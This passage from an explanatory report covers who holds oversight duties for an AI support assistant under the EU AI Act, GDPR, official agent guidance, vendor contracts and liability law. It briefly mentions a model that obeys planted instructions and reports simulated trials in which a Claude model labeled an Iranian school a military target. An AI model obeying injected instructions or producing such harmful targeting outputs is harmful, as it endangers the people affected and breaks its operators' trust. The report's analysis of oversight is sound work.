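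If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also tell them without undue delay. Disclosing an address can create that risk, because one of the 90 people might be hiding from a violent former partner. Even if the company decides that it doesn't need to notify the authority, it must keep a record of the breach.

The EU AI Act adds duties for organizations that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The distributor's support assistant probably isn't high-risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the relevant article as originally adopted. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, so a company should check the current text and the dates that apply to it. In the table, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

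| What happened | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Company that decides how the data is used | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
| Personal data breach likely to put people at high risk | Same company | People affected | Without undue delay |
| Breach at a supplier that handles the data for the company | Supplier | Company | Without undue delay |
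| High-risk AI system may present a risk even when used as instructed | Deploying organization, which must also suspend use | Provider or seller, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay |
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Deploying organization | Provider first, then the importer or seller and the authorities | Immediately |
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Provider | Market surveillance authority | At most 15 days in general, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

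If the deploying organization can't reach the provider, it must follow the provider's reporting rules itself. The organization must also keep the system's automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law requires a different period. The distributor's plan to delete message text after 60 days might therefore be unsuitable for a high-risk system.

These duties belong to the organization, not to the integrator personally. The distributor should name one person in advance, such as its data protection officer or lawyer, to decide what to report and to send the notices. That person should also check whether contracts require notice to an insurer or to business customers. The engineer tells them when the problem began, what data it exposed, how many people it affected and what the company has done. An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard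 for AI similarly calls for documented escalation paths and a human who is accountable for an agent's decisions.

### The authority to stop the system

An integrator needs to be able to switch a system off to oversee it, however good the alerts are. The AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to ensure that the people overseeing them have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. In practice, integrators at other companies need the same things if they are expected to handle incidents.

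The company should give the engineer and the second person who receives alerts a switch that suspends the assistant and disables its service account, without any wider administrator rights. Otherwise, if strangers' details started appearing in the distributor's replies on a Saturday night and the head of IT, who holds the administrator rights, didn't answer the phone, the engineer could not stop the assistant. Either person should be able to stop it alone, but restarting it should take approval from the head of IT and the head of customer service.

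Stopping the assistant creates work for support staff, so the engineer will feel pressure to keep it running. If staff need six minutes per ticket, an hour's stop creates about eight hours of work on average, and 30 hours in a busy hour with 300 tickets. Separate switches for refunds and customer lookups would help, because the assistant could keep answering general questions while the engineer investigates. The head of customer service should also decide beforehand who takes over the tickets.

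Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If the engineer is blamed for one, they will probably wait for more evidence next time, allowing more harm in the meantime. The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and managers should review unnecessary stops to improve the alerts rather than to assign blame. A practice stop every three months would show whether the switch still works and how long it takes to suspend the assistant and revoke its credentials.

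The contract should give an outside contractor the same authority. If the client pays less when the assistant is offline, the contractor loses money by stopping it, so the contract should not count safety stops as downtime.

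## What law, official guidance and contracts ask of each party

The distributor's engineer connects the model, tests it, monitors it and can switch it off, but hardly any law addresses the engineer directly. The main legal duties fall on organizations, such as the company that uses the model, the vendor that supplies it and sometimes a contractor's firm. The engineer does much of the work that lets the company meet its duties, and can add to those duties with a small technical change that management doesn't notice.

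### Provider, deployer and employee

The EU AI Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter as amended in July 2026, shows that both definitions cover individuals as well as companies. A self-employed recruiter who screens applicants with AI can therefore be a deployer.

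An employed integrator is normally neither the provider nor the deployer, because the engineer works on the assistant under the distributor's authority and the assistant carries the distributor's name. The Act also distinguishes the deployer from the people who oversee a system. Under a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, deployers should ensure that the people they assign to oversight are competent.

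The distributor is probably both the provider and the deployer of the assistant its engineer built on the vendor's model. The Act counts a company's first use of a system it built for itself as putting that system into service, so building in-house doesn't avoid the provider role. The vendor is the provider of the model. If the distributor had bought a finished assistant from the vendor, the vendor would be the provider of the assistant too, and the distributor would only be a deployer.

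A contractor's role depends largely on whose name is on the system. If a contractor builds an assistant to order and the client puts it into service under the client's own name, the client is the provider, because the definition of a provider includes having a system developed. If the contractor instead sells the same assistant to several clients under its own brand, the contractor is the provider. Many projects fall between these cases, such as when a contractor adapts one template for ten clients, so the contract should state who puts the system into service and under what name.

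These definitions are hard to apply to unapproved AI. A salesperson who connects a personal agent to the work mailbox is using it for work, so the exception for private use probably doesn't apply. But the company never authorized the agent, and the definitions don't settle whether the salesperson or the company is the deployer.

### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 of the Act sets out deployers' duties, but only for high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain uses listed in an annex, including hiring, managing workers, education and access to essential services. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article's current text.

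The deployer must take technical and organizational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. An integrator can turn many of these instructions into settings. For example, if a hiring tool's instructions state that the provider tested it only on applications in English, the connecting software can send applications in other languages to a person.

The article also requires that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't specify how many hours of training are enough or what counts as support, though the recital mentions an adequate level of AI literacy. For an integrator, support should at least include working time for checking alerts, access to the logs and someone to take over during holidays. A company that adds oversight to an engineer's already full workload may have trouble showing that it provided that support.

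Otherwise, companies are free to organize oversight as they like, provided they carry out the measures the provider has specified.

If the company controls the data that goes into the system, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. In practice, this depends on whoever picks the folders and tables. A tool that rates support employees only on weekday tickets would misjudge those who mostly work weekends, and the engineer who wrote the query may be the only person who knows that weekend tickets are missing.

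Article 26 requires the company to monitor the system and, as described earlier, to suspend it if it is risky, report problems and keep logs. The rule on logs covers only those under the company's control, so the company may not have broken it if the only copy of a conversation is at the vendor and disappears after 30 days. But the company will then have little evidence when someone complains.

An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. If a system for one of the listed uses makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, they can also obtain an explanation of individual decisions. The integrator would probably have to find the records for that explanation.

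Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain insurance decisions must also assess the AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The distributor would need such an assessment if it used AI to judge individual customers' creditworthiness, but not if it used AI to rate its own staff.

### How a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system

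A provider of a high-risk system has far more duties than a deployer. Among other things, it must set up a quality management system, prepare technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and affix a CE marking. For systems that evaluate workers, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself, but this is still a lot of work for a company with one integrator.

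Under Article 25, a deployer, contractor or other third party can take over these duties in three ways. One is to put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, as a contractor might when reselling a hiring tool. In this case, the Act allows contracts to divide the duties differently.

A company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies that system. A modification is substantial if the original provider's conformity assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. For example, an integrator might replace the model behind a purchased hiring tool with a cheaper one. The company remains a deployer if the provider's assessment covered that replacement. If it didn't, and the new model makes the tool less accurate than the Act requires, the company becomes the provider.

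Routine maintenance is often hard to distinguish from substantial modification. The think tank CERRE points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that AI systems change frequently. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such modifications and on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain. An integrator who changes a high-risk system should therefore ask the system's provider in writing which changes the assessment covers.

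The third way is to change the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. This is the easiest to do by accident, because it may require little technical work.

### From answering customers to ranking staff

Suppose the head of customer service wants a fairer way to award bonuses. The assistant's logs show how quickly each support employee works and how often they change its drafts, so the head asks the engineer to have the assistant rank the team. The engineer could do this in an afternoon by giving the assistant new instructions and permission to read the logs. Doing so would break the company's promise to staff about those logs and change the company's position under the AI Act.

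The original support assistant probably isn't high-risk, because answering questions about deliveries and issuing small refunds are not among the listed uses. Monitoring and evaluating workers' performance is a listed use. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems give little weight to the argument, which the head of customer service might make, that a manager will still decide on the bonuses. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the key question is whether the system materially influences decisions about employment. Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* lists rankings and productivity indicators among the outputs that can make a system high-risk even when a person formally decides.

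Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement helps a company comply with the rules for high-risk systems but doesn't change how the system is classified. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, requires human approval for shortlists and final selections, and trains recruiters to notice when its agents misread unusual careers. If a European employer used a system designed this carefully, the approvals would count as good oversight, but the system would still be high-risk.

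The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but not those that profile people. Ranking employees by their individual work records would almost certainly count as profiling.

The distributor built the assistant, so it would change from the provider of an ordinary system to the provider of a high-risk one. If it had bought a finished support assistant and used that to rank staff, Article 25 would probably transfer the provider role for that system from the vendor to the distributor. Either way, the company that chose the new purpose would have the provider's duties.

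The 2026 amendment, discussed below, requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing when a system changes hands in this way. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms could therefore leave the distributor with all of a provider's duties and no right to this help.

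A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies part of it, such as the model, to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will receive. This rule would matter more to the distributor, which rents a model instead of buying a finished assistant. A vendor that doesn't want its model used to evaluate workers may refuse to make such an agreement.

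Vendors can't always avoid the provider role by banning high-risk uses in their terms. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would disregard such a ban if the vendor's examples or marketing promote those uses. If a vendor presents its assistant as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk from the start. The guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind courts even in final form. Still, the integrator should save the vendor's terms and sales material from the time of purchase to help show what the vendor intended the product for.

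Breaches of most duties under the Act, including those of providers and deployers, can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The amendment extended this lower limit to small mid-cap companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees. The distributor has 800 employees, so it does not qualify.

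The release document should therefore state the assistant's purpose, and a new purpose should require new signatures even if nothing else changes. The engineer could then refuse to build the ranking until the head of customer service has consulted the company's lawyer about it.

### Which rules apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Technical standards were late, and many countries hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

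| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Duty to take measures on AI literacy, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| December 2, 2026 | Duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and evaluating workers, including Articles 25 and 26 |
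| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

A high-risk system already in use when its compliance date arrives falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. If the distributor started ranking staff in the autumn of 2027, it might avoid the high-risk rules for a while. Relying on this would be unwise, because the vendor will eventually retire the model, and moving to a new one could count as a significant change.

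The final text keeps the AI literacy duty in a weaker form. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission proposed removing this duty from companies. The final text requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any individual's level. The measures should suit people's experience and the setting in which they use AI.

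The duty also covers other people who operate AI systems on the company's behalf, so it should include a contractor who maintains the assistant. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects companies to document their training and awareness programs but doesn't expect them to certify each person's competence. An hour of training on unjustified refunds would probably be more useful to the distributor's support employees than a general course on how language models work. When the high-risk rules take effect, Article 26 will add stricter requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

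The disclosure duty already affects the distributor. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains that providers must design their systems to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The distributor probably counts as the provider of its assistant, so it should add a disclosure line to each automatic reply. Providers of text-generating systems must also mark the text in a form that software can detect. The engineer should ask the vendor whether the model's output already carries such a mark and whether the ticket software preserves it.

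### Data protection and security duties

The GDPR applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk, and the European Union left it unchanged when it amended the AI Act. If the distributor ranked its staff tomorrow, it would therefore need to comply with the GDPR long before Article 26 takes effect. Some countries' labor laws would also require it to consult employee representatives.

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The distributor is the controller of its customers' data. A vendor that runs a model for business customers normally acts as a processor, but it may be a controller for work it does for its own purposes, such as checking prompts for breaches of its rules.

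An employee who handles personal data as part of the job is neither a controller nor a processor, because the employee acts under the controller's authority. A contractor that stores tickets on its own servers is usually a processor and has its own legal duties. A freelancer who works only inside the distributor's systems, under its direction, may count as part of its staff for this purpose.

The distributor and the vendor need a written contract before the vendor receives any customer data. The contract must limit the vendor to the distributor's documented instructions, require confidentiality and security, control the use of subcontractors, and require the vendor to delete or return the data when the service ends. Lawyers or managers usually sign it, but they depend on the integrator to tell them which fields leave the company, which services receive them and how long they stay in the logs.

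The controller needs a legal basis for using the data, must tell people how it uses their data, and may use no more data than the purpose requires. If the use is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must assess the effects beforehand. The permission table would help with this assessment because it already shows which data the assistant can read and why.

Under the GDPR, both the controller and the processor must have security measures that suit the risk and must test them regularly. It doesn't prescribe a particular login or a number of test tickets. If a customer complains to the authority, the distributor will have to show why it considered its measures sufficient, so the engineer's test records are also legal evidence. The UK's version of the GDPR, which covers the Leeds depot, has largely the same rules. Companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health often have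 further security duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive.

### Guidance from governments

Two sets of official guidance from May 2026 deal with agents more directly than these laws do. Both are voluntary, but a regulator or court may well consider them when deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies address their advice on design mainly to developers, and their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. The distributor's engineer is both developer and operator, so nearly all of the advice applies to that one person.

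The agencies let each organization decide who is accountable, but recommend that its policies "define legal accountability and risk ownership" for agents and assign responsibility for errors. They say that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval. They also advise using only components whose risks the system's owner fully understands and accepts. This standard is hard to meet for a company that rents a model, since the vendor doesn't disclose how it trained the model.

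The agencies' general advice is that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is stricter than most companies' practice. Reading home addresses and issuing refunds are hard to describe as non-sensitive tasks, even with a €100 limit. The distributor could restrict the assistant to general questions, or it could depart from the advice and record who accepted the risk and why. The guidance isn't legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

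IMDA published version 1.5 of Singapore's framework on May 20, 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. The framework states that "organisations and humans remain accountable for the decisions and actions of agents". Besides the leaders and security team mentioned earlier, its example of how to divide the work includes product teams, who design, test and monitor the agent and teach people how to use it, and users, who attend training, follow the rules and report faults.

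An integrator fits best into the product team in this framework. That team doesn't decide what the company should use an agent for, which helps an engineer under pressure to build a staff ranking. The framework is less helpful when one person is both the product team and the security team, as at the distributor.

### What vendor contracts leave to the customer

The terms for business use of AI models have generally resembled other cloud contracts. Vendors revise their terms often and large customers negotiate exceptions, so the integrator needs to see the version that applies to the company's account.

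A vendor typically promises reasonable security and agrees not to train its models on business customers' data without their permission. Several large vendors also promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. That copyright promise wouldn't help the distributor with an unjustified refund or an address sent to a stranger.

The customer is usually responsible for the data it sends, keeping its keys secret and checking whether the answers are good enough for its purpose. The vendor does not guarantee that the answers are correct. If someone steals the distributor's key and runs up charges, the distributor will probably have to pay the bill. Vendors also publish usage policies, and an integrator who ignores one may lose both access to the model and the vendor's help under Article 25.

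Most such contracts cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At an invented price of three cents per ticket, a distributor handling 2,000 tickets a day would pay about €22,000 a year. If a fault at the vendor exposed all 120,000 customer records, and informing and helping each customer cost €1, the distributor would spend €120,000 and could recover less than a fifth of it. Some contracts have a higher cap for data breaches, or no cap for certain kinds of misconduct, so the company should look for these exceptions before it signs.

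The cap limits what the two companies can claim from each other, but it doesn't bind customers, who never agreed to it. Under the GDPR, when a controller and a processor are both responsible for the damage from a breach, an injured person can claim the full amount from either. That company can then try to recover the other's share, but the contract may limit how much it gets.

IMDA advises companies to ask outside suppliers what their agents can do and how they handle data. It also recommends asking for features such as keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't offer these, the company should consider another product or give the agent a narrower task. A small customer can rarely change a large supplier's terms, but its integrator can keep sensitive data out of the connection.

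### When an integrator is personally liable

If the assistant sends customers' details to strangers, the customers will usually claim against the company. In the US, state law generally makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. UK courts similarly ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the work the employer had authorized. An engineer who makes a mistake in a row-level access rule is plainly doing the job, so the employer would normally bear any resulting liability.

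The UK Supreme Court showed the limits of an employer's liability for its employees' conduct in a 2020 case against the supermarket chain Morrisons. An internal auditor with legitimate access to the payroll data of about 100,000 employees had published it online. The court decided that Morrisons was not liable because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta, not the company's business.

Employees can be personally liable for their own wrongs in both countries, but claimants generally prefer to sue the employer, which has more money and usually insurance. Courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so an honest configuration mistake is a weak basis for suing an engineer. Deliberate misuse is much riskier. In the UK, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the controller's consent, so an integrator who looks up a neighbor in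 the customer database could face prosecution.

An employer can in theory try to recover its loss from a careless employee, but this is rare in the UK. US states differ, and California, for example, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. For most employed integrators, the realistic risk after an honest mistake is discipline or dismissal. A signed permission table would show which decisions weren't theirs.

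A contractor is more exposed because the client can sue for breach of contract. UK law generally implies a promise to use reasonable care and skill when a business contracts to provide services, and many US contracts contain a similar promise. If a contractor earns €15,000 for building the distributor's connection and carelessly leaves the customer table open, the client could claim the whole €120,000 cost of dealing with the leak unless the contract caps the contractor's liability.

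The contractor may also have to answer directly to people outside the contract. In both countries, a client is generally not liable for the wrongs of a truly independent contractor, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in a case against Barclays Bank, also in 2020. The client remains liable for its own failings, such as hiring someone obviously unqualified, and it keeps its duties as a data controller. Calling someone a contractor doesn't make them independent in law, because courts look at how the two parties actually work together.

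A contractor should agree on a liability cap, carry professional liability insurance and keep written proof of who approved each permission. Working through a limited company usually protects the contractor's savings from contract claims unless the contractor has given a personal guarantee, but it may not protect them from claims over the contractor's own wrongdoing.

### Duties by party

The table uses the distributor's arrangement, in which an employee or contractor builds an assistant on a vendor's model.

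| Duty | Who has it | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff and others who operate the system | Deploying organization and vendor | AI Act, Article 4 | Binding |
| Tell customers that they are dealing with an AI | Deploying organization, as probable provider of the assistant | AI Act, Article 50 | Binding |
| Follow instructions, assign capable overseers, monitor and keep logs | Deploying organization | AI Act, Article 26 | From December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses |
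| Document and assess a high-risk system before release | Its provider, including a company or contractor that becomes one | AI Act, Articles 16 and 25 | From December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses |
| Agree in writing what information and access a high-risk provider will receive | Vendor and provider | AI Act, Article 25 | From December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses |
| Use personal data lawfully and have a contract with each processor | Deploying organization, as controller | GDPR | Binding |
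| Protect personal data and test the protection | Deploying organization, vendor and any contractor that is a processor | GDPR | Binding |
| Put accountability and risk ownership in writing | Deploying organization | Guidance from six cyber security agencies | Voluntary |
| Divide the work among leaders, product team, security team and users | Deploying organization | Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary |
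| Provide the promised service and security, usually up to a liability cap | Vendor | Contract with the customer | Binding on the two companies |
| Build the connection with reasonable care and skill | Contractor | Contract and national law | Binding |
| Follow the employer's lawful instructions and access rules | Employed integrator | Employment contract and national law | Binding |

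## Who should be responsible for what

The law gives most oversight duties to organizations and largely leaves them to divide the work among their people, so the distributor's managers must decide what to ask of the engineer, what to demand from the vendor and what to do themselves.

### Four tests

Arguments about who should hold a duty usually rest on one of four tests: who knows of the risk, who can change it, who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, or who profits from the activity.

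Lawyers often consider knowledge and control together when assigning responsibility. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, study how UK rules for online platforms, data protection law, UK financial regulation and the EU AI Act deal with AI that acts without human approval. They cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that a responsible party must have both knowledge and control at the same time. The distributor's engineer may know that the assistant's service account can read credit limits, but only the head of IT can withdraw that permission. Neither meets Fraser and Suzor's condition until the engineer tells the head of IT about the permission.

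The cost test comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks it as the most important book in fifty years on tort theory, which concerns who should pay for harm outside a contract. Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider" is the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost. Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

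Calabresi and Hirschoff developed the idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) and compared it with the Learned Hand test for negligence. Under the Hand test, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. Suppose the distributor can limit the assistant to one customer's records for €400 a year, and that without the limit there is a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs €120,000. The expected loss of €1,200 a year is more than the cost of the precaution, so a court would find the distributor negligent for skipping it.

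Calabresi and Hirschoff would instead have the court ask who was in the best position to make this comparison and act on the result. At the distributor, the engineer could make the comparison in a few minutes but couldn't act on it without the head of IT.

The benefit test has a long history in law. American lawyers use the term enterprise liability for the view that a business should bear the losses its activity predictably causes, even if nobody was careless. The business can spread these losses over the customers who benefit. The test is a better guide to who should pay than to who should do the work, because a company can profit from an assistant without its executives knowing which folders the assistant should not be able to read.

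### The integrator

The engineer who connected the assistant knows that it takes its customer numbers from the ticket software, so they would think to check it after an update to that software. The vendor has never seen the ticket software, and the managers who signed the release have probably forgotten the detail. The engineer's knowledge is the best reason to give them a large share of the oversight.

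*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) gives an example of how much such knowledge can matter. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who work on AI, including system integrators, at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. A client had asked one engineer's team for "object tracking" in a garment factory. The engineer watched the client's videos, in which people worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system would also record their breaks. Widder and Nafus think this engineer may have been the only one who looked at the data.

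The team avoided the project by giving it a low priority until the client withdrew. If the team had had the authority to refuse the project, it wouldn't have needed to delay.

The main objection to relying on integrators is that they lack authority. The distributor's engineer can't approve permissions, hire a second reviewer or turn down a project. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness of responsible AI had grown, but these people often still lacked the expertise, training and organizational support to do the work well. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the evidence is mostly practitioners' accounts of their own obstacles. They may find it easier to criticize their employer than themselves, but the complaint appears in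 many companies and roles.

An integrator's knowledge also has gaps. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organization in an AI supply chain can add its own standing instructions to a model but cannot see the others'. If the vendor of a ready-made assistant tells the model to keep its answers short, the assistant might leave out a condition of the distributor's returns policy. The engineer would see the incomplete replies but not the instruction that caused them.

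Despite these limits, the integrator is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) gives that name to people who take the blame for failures in automated systems they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming these people similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators wrongly concluded there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Early news reports mainly blamed the operators, although the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters and its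 designers had left out the indicator.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that attention to those mistakes hid the decisions of people with more control. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate this, so they don't show how often it happens. The argument also shouldn't excuse an integrator who knew about a risk and had control over it. An engineer who learns what happened at PocketOS and still leaves an administrator's key in a file that an agent can read deserves much of the blame for the result.

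When the assistant sends a stranger's address to a customer, the engineer's position is much like the operators'. The first log entry anyone finds will show the assistant looking up the wrong record, and the engineer built the assistant. It takes more work to discover that an update to the ticket software supplied the wrong number, and still more to find out why nobody told the engineer about it.

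### The vendor

Only the vendor can retrain the model, and a repair reaches every customer. As an invented example, suppose a model tends to obey a certain kind of planted instruction, and the vendor needs 2,000 hours to correct this. If each of its 10,000 customers would otherwise spend 20 hours on a workaround, the repair saves them 200,000 hours. When a fault affects all of a vendor's many customers, the vendor can usually prevent it with the least total work.

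*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), a conceptual paper, argues that AI providers depend much less on any one customer than the customer depends on them. Providers can therefore impose contracts that let them change or withdraw a service while denying liability for the consequences of its use. The paper compares this with Helen Nissenbaum's 1990s observation that software sellers demanded strong property rights but accepted as little accountability as they could.

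Cen and colleagues likewise describe control concentrating among a few large suppliers while uses and risks multiply further down the chain. They started their search with 36 large model providers, so their map is densest around those companies and may make them look somewhat more central than they are.

Defenders of the vendor usually reply that it can't see what its customers do. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what an organization can see along a supply chain its "accountability horizon". An organization generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with, but little beyond that. The provider doesn't know everything its model is used for, and the customer doesn't know how the provider trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody knows or controls enough of both the model's development and its use to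 assess the risks reliably. They therefore doubt that risk assessments, on which much AI regulation depends, suit these supply chains.

Providers could see further if they checked who their customers were and what they planned to do, as banks do, or monitored use for signs of abuse. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such measures would let them see only one or two steps further. The distributor's customers would also lose a good deal of privacy if it let the vendor read all 2,000 tickets a day, and the vendor still wouldn't know which refunds the returns policy allows.

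### Claude in the Maven system

The 2026 war in Iran is a much more serious test of the argument that vendors can't see enough. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran within Maven, a targeting system that the data company Palantir supplies to the US military. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the system to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On February 28, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab.

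Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. He also said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), so nobody outside the investigation can say whether Claude contributed to the strike.

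If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic did not know enough to be held responsible for this strike. The military chose the targets and was best placed to know how old its intelligence was. It could probably also have checked most easily whether a building on its list was now a school. Palantir was in the integrator's position, between the model and the military's data.

But Anthropic may have been able to find out. In his statement, Amodei didn't say whether the company had asked, whether its contract entitled it to an answer or whether military secrecy prevented one. Before a vendor supplies a model for a use this dangerous, it can demand to be told the results of any investigation. If the customer refuses, the vendor can still decide whether to supply the model, even if it can't control how the model is used later.

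The human who makes the final decision may not have much control either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. If each target took ten minutes to check, about seven people would have had to work around the clock. The military could easily assign more people than that, but unless we know how many people checked the targets and how long they spent, we can infer little about the quality of the checks from the fact that a human was involved.

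A later test weakens the argument that vendors can't foresee harmful uses. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports on simulated trials that Vals, a company that evaluates AI, ran with Claude Opus 5.5. In 69% to 72% of them, the model labeled a primary school in Iran a military target. This doesn't show what an earlier Claude model did in February, and a simulation may leave out checks that a real targeting system includes. Still, Vals found a dangerous tendency without access to a real military deployment, and a vendor could run similar tests before supplying a model for this purpose. Similarly, a vendor that has never seen the distributor's tickets can test its model on thousands of invented ones, including some from customers who lie about a refund.

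### The deploying organization

The distributor decided to use an assistant, chose its tasks and gets most of the benefit. If staff need six minutes per ticket and the assistant handles half of the 2,000 daily tickets without help, it saves 100 hours of work a day. At €25 an hour, that is more than €900,000 a year. The vendor receives €22,000 in fees, and the engineer's salary does not change.

These savings also make it hard for the company to argue that it lacks the time for oversight. The engineer's monitoring plan takes seven hours a week, and approving every refund takes about 47. Together they use less than 8% of the 700 hours the assistant saves each week. A company that leaves the monitoring to the engineer's spare time is choosing to keep nearly all of those hours when it could use a small share of them for proper oversight.

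Reed and colleagues would keep the organization that uses an AI system primarily responsible, but would also consider what developers, integrators and others contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research, but the proposal would add to the responsibilities of companies like it, so it doesn't obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

The organization may not know enough to meet its responsibilities. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from it. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential, may not realize that it has created one, or may supply a part that becomes risky only in combination with others. For example, the ticket software and the assistant may each work as designed, but the update makes a customer number mean something different in each.

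Interviews in Ireland and the UK suggest that many companies accept this ignorance. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals at companies that use AI in their core business, several of them mid-level IT staff. Ten complained of having to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith", and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Three regarded the AI provider or product developer as accountable for the system, but all three were among those relying on blind faith, so they couldn't check that party's work. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and a sample of 15 is too small to represent an industry.

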